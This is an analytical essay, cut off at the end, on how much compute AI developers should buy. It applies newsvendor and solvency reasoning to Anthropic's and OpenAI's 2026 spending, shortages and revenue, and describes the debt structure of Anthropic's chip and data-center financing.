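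Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, later forecast slower growth in an August 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. He expected the world to add about 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. Added to existing capacity, that would make more than 200 by the end of 2028. At Amodei's prices, 200 gigawatts would still cost $2 trillion to $3 trillion a year.

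Patel objected that this figure was for the whole industry. He reckoned that Anthropic alone might have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, costing about $100 billion a year. Amodei said Patel's numbers were too small but would not give his own.

Patel was right that the industry's total cannot show whether Anthropic buys enough, but it does suggest why a single developer might be more careful than the industry as a whole. A cloud company can rent its data centers to whichever developer wins the customers, while Anthropic has to predict both how much AI people will buy and how much of it they will buy from Anthropic. But Dylan Patel says that most compute has a customer under contract well before anyone builds it, because lenders want that commitment. If every developer were as cautious as Amodei, much of the capacity in his forecast would never get built.

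Amodei also said that the world could not physically produce $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027. That is a good reason not to order $10 trillion, but it has no bearing on whether Anthropic should have ordered another $50 billion.

### Which of Patel's objections survive

Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run a real country of geniuses. If a bank or a drug company didn't want to hire the geniuses, they could start their own companies or work on better AI. This is a good answer to the problem of slow customers, but it assumes that the geniuses exist when the bills are due. Amodei asked what would happen if they came in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027. A company that had ordered for the earlier date would spend a year paying for data centers running ordinary AI.

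Even real geniuses might not earn money quickly; Patel allowed a year for clinical trials. AI research pays off sooner, because a better model attracts customers as soon as it goes on sale. Developers already value this use of compute highly. Dylan Patel estimated that by August 2026 they were using about 60% of their compute for research and training, and he expected the share to rise even as serving customers became more profitable. In Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, the transcript of a May 2026 interview, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, says that the compute the company's own employees use could bring in billions of dollars if Anthropic sold it instead. Spare compute is therefore worth something to a developer, which makes overbuying less wasteful than Amodei's examples imply, although the developer can't rely on it to pay that year's bills.

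Patel's strongest point is about rivals. Amodei had asked whether there was substantially more to gain from $1 trillion of compute a year than from $300 billion. "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is," Patel answered. Amodei conceded some gain but said that the competitor might go bankrupt first. A bankruptcy would help Anthropic only if it happened before the competitor pulled ahead, and if no richer company rescued the competitor or took over its data centers. Google, which has a large advertising business to draw on, is much less likely to fail than a start-up.

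Economists have found the same tension in other settings. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that waiting for more information is usually valuable when an investment is hard to reverse and its payoff is uncertain. In its model of a race to build human-level AI, the fear of losing to a rival outweighs the value of waiting, and the racers don't slow down even when a disaster would do more damage. The model is about when to deploy AI, but a company deciding how much compute to order faces similar pressures. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) calls underinvestment an "often overlooked" danger for AI firms, because users may leave and competitors, including Chinese ones, may gain ground.

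The objection about profits is weaker. Anthropic had told investors that it planned to be profitable from 2028, the year when the geniuses might arrive, and Patel asked why it wouldn't reinvest the money. Amodei replied with a made-up example in which a developer pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. The other half goes to training, and the developer makes a $50 billion profit. If customers need only $30 billion of compute, revenue falls to $90 billion, and the developer loses $10 billion but has $70 billion of compute for research. If they need $70 billion, it makes a $110 billion profit but has only $30 billion of compute for research.

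In this example, unexpectedly high profits suggest that the company bought too little compute. Patel asked whether planning for a profit therefore meant planning to underinvest. Amodei said no, and his figures support him, because a company that predicts demand perfectly still makes $50 billion. Patel then asked why it should not spend that $50 billion on more training. Amodei answered that returns to training are logarithmic, so each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. A company can make a large profit overall even if spending another dollar would earn back less than a dollar. Planned profits are therefore poor evidence that Anthropic spends less than would be best for the company.

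They are better evidence that the industry spends less than would be best for its customers. Amodei expects three or four developers to share the market in a Cournot equilibrium, in which each firm limits how much it sells because selling more would lower the price. In the simplest textbook version, three identical firms together supply 75% of what a fully competitive market would, and four supply 80%. Customers would gain more from the missing capacity than it would cost to provide, but the firms would earn less if they built it.

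### How much to order

Amodei's decision resembles the newsvendor problem, in which a newspaper seller has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. A seller who buys too few loses sales, and any unsold papers are worthless by evening.

Suppose a developer loses a margin of m for each unit of compute that it lacks, plus s in strategic value because customers and research go to rivals. Each idle unit costs c. If F is the probability that demand will be no higher than the order, then one more unit has a probability F of sitting idle and 1 − F of being needed. The developer should keep adding units until the two expected losses are equal:

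(1 − F)(m + s) = Fc

which gives

F = (m + s) / (m + s + c)

The best order therefore covers demand up to percentile F. If F is 67%, the developer should buy enough compute to have a 67% chance of meeting demand, by its own estimate, and accept a 33% chance of a shortage.

In Amodei's example, $50 billion of compute for serving customers brings in $150 billion, or $3 per dollar of compute. A developer therefore loses $2 in margin for each dollar of compute it is short (m = 2) and $1 for each dollar of compute left idle (c = 1). With no strategic value, it maximizes expected profit by buying enough compute to meet demand at the 67th percentile of its forecast.

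This leaves out training, on which the company spends just as much. If training has to grow in step with sales, it takes $2 of compute to earn $3. The margin falls to $1 and the cost of overbuying rises to $2, so the best order drops to the 33rd percentile. A company that followed this rule would run short two times out of three and seem in hindsight to keep underinvesting, even though it had maximized its expected profit.

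| Strategic value lost per missing unit | Best order, serving customers only | Best order, training included |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67th percentile | 33rd percentile |
| $1 | 75th percentile | 50th percentile |
| $7 | 90th percentile | 80th percentile |

The relevant column depends on what the developer is deciding. Once it has settled its training budget, it can treat training as a fixed cost, because the same model can serve any number of customers. A developer choosing how big to be in two years has to count the costs of both training and serving customers.

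The strategic values in the table are plausible if the stakes are as high as Amodei says. If the prize is $10 trillion, as in the earlier example of the marginal rule, a $10 billion shortage of serving capacity gives an s of $1 if it lowers the company's chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points, and $7 if it lowers it by 0.7 points. Nobody has measured how much a shortage lowers that chance, so a reasonable person could choose any row.

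Margins have risen since Amodei gave his example. In August 2026, Dylan Patel put the cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million per megawatt. With those figures, the amount of compute to buy rises to between the 70th and 80th percentiles of forecast demand if all of it serves customers. If 60% of it goes to research and training, the range is between the 25th and 50th percentiles.

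The formula also needs adjusting because developers can trade compute after ordering it. A company that can resell idle compute for half what it paid has a c of 0.5, which raises the best order from the 67th percentile to the 80th. A company that is short can sometimes buy more at the last minute, and in March 2026 Patel suggested a markup of about 50%. If late compute were always available at that price, each dollar of missing capacity would cost only 50 cents extra, and the best order would fall to the 33rd percentile even without counting training.

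Both adjustments depend on how scarce compute is. When it is scarce, late buyers pay high prices and owners can resell at a profit, so ordering early is better. Dylan Patel says that SpaceX was selling capacity in 2026 for $25 million to $40 million per megawatt, two to three times the usual price. When compute is plentiful, waiting costs little and spare capacity is hard to sell. Amodei's claim that no hedge could save him is therefore too strong if Anthropic only loses customers to OpenAI, since OpenAI would then need the compute. The claim is much closer to the truth if demand for AI is lower than expected everywhere, because every developer would be trying to sell at once.

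### When the risk of ruin overrides the formula

The newsvendor formula gives the hundredth billion dollars of losses the same weight as the first, even though large enough losses can bankrupt a developer. A newspaper seller who overbuys one day can try again the next, whereas a bankrupt developer loses whatever chance it had of controlling the most advanced AI. Raising the estimated value of that control therefore doesn't necessarily justify buying more compute.

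For example, suppose a large order would raise a company's chance of winning from 30% to 40% if the company survives, but would also bring a 30% risk of bankruptcy. The chance of winning would then be 70% of 40%, or 28%, which is lower than without the order, whether the prize is worth $1 billion or $10 trillion. In this case, the order makes sense only if the risk of bankruptcy is below 25%. Shareholders who cared only about money might accept somewhat more risk, because they can lose no more than their shares are worth and lenders would bear part of the loss.

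To limit this risk, Anthropic has a rule that it should be able to pay for the compute it has ordered even if revenue is so low that there was only a 10% chance of its being that low or lower. Amodei described the rule at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in December 2025, saying that the company wanted to be confident "even in the 10th percentile scenario". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk* includes the end of his sentence, "we think we can pay for it". Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* omits it, so the shortened quote could be mistaken for a plan to buy only enough compute for very low demand. How much Anthropic can order under this rule depends on its margins and its cash.

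Amodei's own numbers illustrate the difference. He said at the summit that he did not know whether Anthropic's 2026 revenue would be $20 billion or $50 billion. Suppose these were the 10th and 90th percentiles, and that compute costs two-thirds of the revenue it can support. With $20 billion of revenue and no other money, Anthropic could pay for $20 billion of compute, enough to serve $30 billion of demand. That order would pass the 10th-percentile test and cover demand up to the 44th percentile.

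The next table shows the same calculation for revenue two years ahead, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, which is roughly what growth of three to ten times a year would produce. Both columns assume that demand follows a lognormal distribution, a bell curve for growth rates.

| Revenue that the order could support | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed 10th to 90th percentile of demand | $20–50 billion | $100 billion–$1 trillion |
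| Middle of the range (50th percentile) | $32 billion | $316 billion |
| Newsvendor order, serving customers only (67th) | $37 billion | $466 billion |
| Newsvendor order, training included (33rd) | $27 billion | $215 billion |
| Largest order that passes the solvency test | $30 billion (44th) | $150 billion (20th) |

A developer ordering one year ahead can place the more cautious of the two newsvendor orders and still pass the solvency test, but one ordering two years ahead would fail the test with either. The longer a developer has to wait for its data centers, the wider its range of possible revenue, and the further the largest order that passes the test falls below the order that would maximize its expected profit. Strategic value widens this gap because it raises the newsvendor order without giving the developer more cash.

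The top of even the wide range may have been too low, since Fortune reports that revenue and usage grew at an annualized 80-fold rate in the first quarter of 2026. But a higher upper limit would not have changed the solvency test, which depends only on the bad outcomes.

Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had bought enough compute to benefit from "pretty strong upside worlds", though not from another full tenfold increase. According to Sozai, Rao says the company wants to be toward the top end of the possible outcomes and builds flexibility into its contracts. An order that large passes the test only if the company can rely on something besides its worst-case revenue, such as higher margins, the right to cancel, or investors' money. In the two-year example, the company would need an extra $210 billion to place the 67th-percentile order and still pay its bills at the 10th percentile. In the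 one-year example, it would need less than $5 billion, a small part of the $30 billion Anthropic raised in February 2026.

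## Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026: what caution and boldness cost

Going into 2026, Anthropic wanted to be able to pay for its compute even if revenue came in near the bottom of its forecasts. OpenAI ordered more and relied on investors and partners to cover its losses until revenue caught up. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025, and Epoch's middle estimates for the end of that year put the difference at about a third.

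Demand for Anthropic's products then grew much faster than the company had planned for. Companies lose the most from cautious spending in such a year, so 2026 is a good test of how large those losses can be, but not of how much a company can lose by spending boldly when demand falls short of expectations.

### Anthropic runs short

Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. By May 2026, it had passed $47 billion, a figure also given in PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026). At the tenfold yearly growth Amodei had described in February, it would have reached only about $23 billion by then. Much of the increase came from Claude Code and Cowork, a similar tool for office work. Demand for the two products surprised the company, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

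By April, paying customers were running into usage limits and outages, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports. When Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, OpenAI announced it would double its own limits. Amodei signaled that he would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too much compute.

In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, whose xAI division competes with it, $1.25 billion a month for compute through May 2029. The payments could total up to $45 billion, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Parekh. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts this and a later agreement together at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. That is $37 billion a year, nearly the rate at which Anthropic was spending on all its compute in the third quarter.

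Anthropic's filings for its initial public offering show how expensive the rush was. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the quarterly revenue and operating results, and Cape Fear Advisors gives the compute costs.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
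| Compute and infrastructure | Unknown | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | Unknown | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its third-quarter compute bill, on short-term compute. According to the filing, this "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. Anthropic blames the quarter's loss mainly on this compute and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The filing does not name the supplier. SpaceX earned $5.0 billion that quarter from an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

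Other companies were short of compute too. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write) the world's hardware could process was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. If those estimates are right, some demand had to go unmet, however well each developer had planned. By buying more, Anthropic would mostly have shifted the shortage to other companies.

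### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic responded with a very large number of new contracts. The published totals cover different things.

| Date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About December 2025 | $180 billion | Planned server rental through 2029 |
| Late September 2026 | $518 billion | Compute bill in the IPO filing, as first reported |
| October 26, 2026 | Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases and chip leases in the public filing |
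| November 2, 2026 | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, first amendment |
| November 10, 2026 | $900.9 billion | The same, second amendment |

Parekh reports the $180 billion plan. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) gives the September figure, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives the October figure. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a much lower total for the same document, so much of the apparent growth between September and November may come from differences in what people counted.

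According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of that total by the end of 2030. The other $449 billion falls almost entirely between 2031 and 2045. The sum through 2030 is best compared with the $180 billion Anthropic had planned to spend through 2029, since the periods are similar. It is two and a half times as large, though it covers one more year.

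Only $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, about as much as Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. An average of $117 billion a year is due over the following three and a quarter years.

Anthropic could avoid some of these payments, because about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in the first amendment depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing, or can be terminated. Nearly all of that would fall due after September 2027, so it gives Anthropic little relief in the first year. The firmest obligations are to three cloud companies, which Anthropic has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimums of $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic can get out of even these contracts if the supplier commits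 a serious breach and fails to fix it, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026).

Anthropic's customers have promised far less. Many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned.

The company has a lot of cash, however. Mowshowitz calculates from the October filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. On November 19, it raised another $81.3 billion at $83 a share in the largest IPO in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Two days earlier, Anthropic had still proposed a price of $70 to $78 in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*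 (2026) reports that the shares ended their first day just above $97.

By a rough calculation, the new contracts would leave Anthropic about $50 billion short at the end of 2030 if its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level and its other costs also stayed level. It would take in about $290 billion and could add about $210 billion in cash, for a total of $500 billion. It would owe $452 billion under its commitments and about $96 billion for other costs. A separate $26 billion share placement, which EconoTimes says Anthropic planned alongside the IPO, would halve the gap, and canceling some contracts might close it.

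Anthropic could come close to paying its bills through 2030 even with no revenue growth. If revenue halved and stayed there, the company would fall about $190 billion short and be in serious trouble. The $900.9 billion total reflects a change in Anthropic's revenue and cash more than a change in Amodei's caution.

### OpenAI's plans and its actual spending

OpenAI's announced totals are also hard to compare. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) describes an increase in July. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, a presentation OpenAI prepared that month for a computing deal gave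 a still higher figure, $856 billion. The presentation counted infrastructure as well as compute, which may explain part of the rise.

Signed contracts are better evidence than targets. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of them for OpenAI in November, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. OpenAI hasn't published a filing like Anthropic's, so outsiders don't know how much of that total it could cancel.

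Actual spending is much smaller so far. Epoch AI says OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If OpenAI keeps to both that figure and the $856 billion plan, it will have to spend an average of about $200 billion a year from 2027 to 2030.

OpenAI has not published its quarterly compute bill, but its results set an upper limit. In the third quarter, it took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). On that measure, its total costs, including staff, were about $21 billion. A compute bill of $12 billion to $14 billion would fit both this total and the $50 billion commitment.

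The shortage affected OpenAI despite its large orders. 金融界's *OpenAI上调2030年算力支出预测至7500亿美元 仍称算力不足* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site, says that the company still had far too little compute in September. Most of the six gigawatts it had ordered from Oracle was still in development. Compute ordered in 2025 can't serve customers in 2026 if the data center doesn't open until 2028.

### How the two companies did

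| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth from a year earlier | 12-fold | Almost threefold |
| Adjusted operating result | About $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Compute spending | $9.9 billion in the third quarter | About $50 billion planned for all of 2026 |
| Yearly growth in compute spending | Fourfold | Threefold |
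| Signed compute contracts, by AIStockWire's count | $671.5 billion | $730.4 billion |

The revenue figures exaggerate Anthropic's lead. Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through partners such as cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only part of it. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion in late November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Axios later learned that a $70 billion figure that circulated in September included partner sales in full, as Anthropic's does. Counted that way, the two companies' revenues were about equal in the early fall, although OpenAI had been far ahead a year before.

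Each company chooses its own adjustments to profit, but those choices are unlikely to explain a gap of more than $13 billion in one quarter. OpenAI is also using up its cash faster than it expected. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that this year's total is running about 80% above an earlier figure, which implies that the earlier figure was about $25 billion. It attributes the increase to a sharp rise in spending in the second half of the year. Revenue did not fall short of OpenAI's plan, since the July presentation forecast about $36 billion for 2026 and third-quarter sales were $10 billion.

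Compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic, the more cautious company, and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic spent just $433 million in 2023, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of $39 billion a year. OpenAI's rate that quarter was about $55 billion a year, if its $50 billion for 2026 is spread over the year in line with its trend. If both trends continued, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in about the fall of 2027.

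Spending is an imperfect measure of compute, though, because the companies pay different prices. Ordering early may have saved OpenAI a lot of money. If it had bought half of its 2026 compute late and at double the price, it would have paid $75 billion instead of $50 billion for the same chips.

### What the shortage cost Anthropic

The easiest cost to estimate is the higher price of short-term compute. The filing doesn't give the markup. Dylan Patel's figures for SpaceX suggest two to three times the usual price, and in March Dwarkesh Patel guessed one and a half times.

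| Price of short-term compute compared with multi-year contracts | Extra cost in the third quarter | Operating profit without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | $1.7 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2 times | $2.5 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 3 times | $3.3 billion | $2.8 billion |

At any of these prices, Anthropic would have made an operating profit without the markup. The markup will cost more as SpaceX delivers more compute. At double the usual price, it would total about $19 billion a year across both SpaceX contracts. Some of that money buys flexibility, because Anthropic can drop these contracts on 90 days' notice, which it cannot do with most of its other compute.

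Lost sales are much harder to estimate, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how much demand it turned away. If it failed to serve 10% of demand in the second quarter, it lost about $1.3 billion in revenue, and if it failed to serve 20%, $2.9 billion. Most of that would have been profit, since serving customers cost only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of the year, according to Kahn's figures.

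Anthropic's sales growth slowed in the third quarter, when it added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue, compared with $6.8 billion in the second. Mowshowitz gives several possible reasons other than the shortage. Users disliked some of Anthropic's models, OpenAI's Astra impressed them, and some customers objected to how long Anthropic keeps data from its Fable model. Demand may also dip in the summer. The limits and outages were already a problem in April, at the start of Anthropic's fastest quarter of growth.

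Customers also did not leave in large numbers. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier, including those who had since left, were together spending about nine times as much. Some of the demand was also not worth serving, since Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or about $2 billion, came from customers who broke its usage rules.

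The shortage's effect on Anthropic's research is unknown. Axios reports that Anthropic scheduled training around peak hours, so the shortage disrupted research somewhat. But research still received most of the compute. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of the year, four times what it spent on serving customers. The $9.7 billion probably includes some other costs, because otherwise Anthropic's compute spending would have fallen between the first and second quarters. Even so, a company that uses most of its compute for research can serve more customers by training less. Anthropic lost sales partly because it protected its research, so adding a full estimate of lost research to a full estimate of lost sales would count the same missing chips twice.

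Anthropic shows no sign of lasting damage from starting the year with about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI. In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The ranking is evidence that a moderate disadvantage in compute doesn't decide the race within a year. Still, more compute might have given Anthropic a larger lead or helped it avoid its weak summer. Rankings also change quickly. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put the company in "pole position" but warned that its lead might not last.

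Buying late also left Anthropic dependent on a competitor. If the $5.0 billion of short-term compute came from SpaceX at two to three times the usual price, SpaceX supplied between a quarter and a third of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter. Anthropic provided about a third of SpaceX's revenue, which helped pay for a rival's AI. Cape Fear Advisors points out that SpaceX could give notice on the first contract from January 2027 and on the second from March. Most of the conditional capacity Anthropic has ordered would arrive after that.

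### A bad decision or bad luck

A shortage alone doesn't prove that Anthropic made a mistake, since even the best order will sometimes turn out too small. Some observers think it did make one. The newsletter writer taekim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Altman was right and that Anthropic would probably suffer for underestimating demand. Underestimating demand was a mistake only if Anthropic could have known better when it placed its orders.

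Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the full year will reach about $50 billion even if the fourth quarter only matches the third. That is at or above the top of the range Amodei gave in December 2025, and the newsvendor example treated the top of that range as the 90th percentile.

His range was reasonable given what people knew. Epoch AI cites an optimistic projection of $4.5 billion for Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Epoch AI's *Anthropic could surpass OpenAI* found that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown tenfold a year since it first reached $1 billion, but only sevenfold a year since July 2025. Starting from $4.5 billion, revenue in 2026 would be $45 billion at the faster rate and about $32 billion at the slower one, and both companies expected growth to slow. Anthropic also had to reserve much of its 2026 capacity in 2024 and 2025, when it knew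 even less.

A bolder policy would have reduced the shortage but not prevented it. In the newsvendor example, the largest order that passed the solvency test could support $30 billion of revenue, and the order that maximized expected profit from serving customers could support $37 billion. Actual revenue is $50 billion. By this reckoning, caution accounts for about a third of the $20 billion gap, and unexpectedly high demand for the rest.

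That third was probably a mistake, though a small one. Anthropic could easily have afforded the larger order, and the high price of late compute was another reason to place it. Dylan Patel's figures imply a markup of 100% to 200% on late compute, rather than 50%, which raises the best order from the 33rd percentile of demand to between the 50th and 67th. The order that passed the solvency test was at the 44th percentile.

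Someone who believed Amodei's public forecasts could criticize him more harshly, because a "country of geniuses" within a few years would make revenue far above the recent trend more likely. If the 90th percentile for revenue had been $100 billion instead of $50 billion, 2026 would have been a good year but not an extraordinary one, though the solvency test would still have limited the order.

Anthropic has since found a cheaper way to prepare for high demand. Under an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, it secures data center space early and waits to commit to chips until it has a better idea of its needs. If demand falls short, an empty building costs much less than one full of aging chips. This only works if chips are available on fairly short notice, and in 2026 they often weren't.

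OpenAI's policy is harder to judge. The company lost far more money than Anthropic in the third quarter, and its revenue then stopped growing for two months while its compute bill rose. But much of the spending went toward future models, which would bring in revenue later, and two months is a short time. Investors penalized OpenAI somewhat for its boldness. Axios reported in April that demand for its shares had weakened while Anthropic was gaining a reputation for discipline.

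By November, the two companies' policies had become more alike. AIStockWire's contract totals for the two companies differ by less than 10%. They equal about ten years of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate and about 15 years of OpenAI's at its November rate. Counting partner sales in full would lower OpenAI's figure to about ten years. Both companies are now exposed to a fall in the price of compute. Around the start of December, The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates for Nvidia chips. If this continues, the multi-year contracts that looked cheap in the summer of 2026 could prove expensive, and Anthropic may benefit from being able to leave SpaceX on 90 days' notice.

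## The $35 billion chip financing for Anthropic: is capital the limit?

In November 2025, Anthropic had annualized revenue of less than $9 billion and announced plans to invest $50 billion in American data centers. By August 2026, investors had agreed to lend nearly the whole amount, for chips and buildings that Anthropic would use but not own. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced the loans and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier developers' compute, but two months later many lenders were pulling back.

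A shortage of capital could explain low spending even if Amodei were not cautious at all. A developer might rightly want more compute but find nobody willing to pay for it.

### How Anthropic got the chips without buying them

About $35 billion of the money pays for TPUs, AI chips that Google develops with the chip company Broadcom. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone announced the deal in June. Apollo (2026), which led the deal, called it the largest private financing ever.

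A special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this deal, borrows $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic itself borrows nothing, but its lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the vehicle can sell the chips. Lenders provide the money in about 16 installments as the chips arrive, which keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment available to sell.

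Apollo's Atlas SP Partners unit owns the vehicle and put in $0.8 billion, according to 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. Debt therefore covers about 98% of the total. Lenders accepted so little equity largely because Broadcom gave them a backstop, a promise to cover most of their possible losses.

The debt comes in three tranches, or slices with different claims on the vehicle's money.

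| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop | Repayment after a default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury debt | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

Banks bought A1. Insurers and other institutions, including Apollo's own insurance arm, bought A2.

Suppose Anthropic stops paying when the vehicle still owes $20 billion on A1 and A2 and $3 billion on B. Broadcom can take over the lease. If it doesn't, the vehicle sells the chips, and the sale price determines who loses money.

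| Chips sell for | A1 and A2 receive from the sale | Broadcom adds | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | $12 billion | $8 billion | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $22 billion | $20 billion | Nothing | $2 billion |

Broadcom therefore pays only if Anthropic defaults and the chips also sell for too little to cover the debt. The most it could owe is reportedly $29 billion, falling to zero as the vehicle repays the debt. But a default and low chip prices would probably happen together, because Anthropic is most likely to default if demand for AI disappoints. Used AI chips would then be cheap, and Broadcom would be selling fewer new ones.

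### What the backstop is worth

A2 pays 2.75 percentage points less than B, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this difference as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's backstop to investors, because A2's holders are also repaid first. Even without the backstop, A2 would be safer than B and should pay less than B's 8.5%. If investors would have accepted 7.5%, for example, the backstop would account for 1.75 points of the difference and the earlier repayment for the other point.

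This bound applies only to the interest rate. Investors who bought $4.5 billion of unbacked debt might not have bought $34.5 billion of it at any interest rate, so the backstop may have mattered most by allowing such a large deal. Some bidders had not seen Anthropic's accounts, according to 张 in *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？*.

Broadcom can make only so many such promises. In May 2026, it had $65 billion of debt and $19.6 billion in cash, and the rating agency S&P judged the deal mildly negative for Broadcom's credit. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was still wary of such guarantees in March, 张 reports, but Nvidia was already using similar financing to sell its chips.

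Broadcom (2026) presents the deal as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts of compute through 2028, with Anthropic and OpenAI among the customers. At the same price per gigawatt, that would cost about $700 billion. Backstops on the same terms could expose Broadcom to almost $590 billion of losses, or 30 times its cash, although the early debts would shrink before the last ones began. *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) reports that by August Broadcom was already in talks to raise more than $60 billion of further chip debt for Anthropic and others. Developers may run out of companies strong enough to guarantee their loans while investors still have money to lend.

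### The data centers

The chips also need buildings and power. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers for Anthropic.

| Project | Capacity for computing equipment | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
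| River Bend | 245 MW | $3.3 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |
| Total | 1,428 MW | $15.2 billion | $10.6 million |

Fluidstack, a company that operates data centers for AI developers, will rent the buildings from the project companies and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google protects lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

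At Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf has promised to finish the buildings, and Fluidstack's lease then runs for ten years, with options for ten more. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or pay a lump sum toward the debt. In return, Google received the right to acquire shares in TeraWulf. Lenders still charge 7.75%, two percentage points more than on A2. Google's support begins only when each lease does, so lenders bear more of the risk that construction runs late.

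Google profits when Anthropic uses more TPUs, and its parent, Alphabet, owns about 14% of Anthropic, according to 张. If Anthropic failed, Google could lose a large customer and have to pay rent on the empty buildings, and Alphabet's investment could collapse.

### What happened in the fall of 2026

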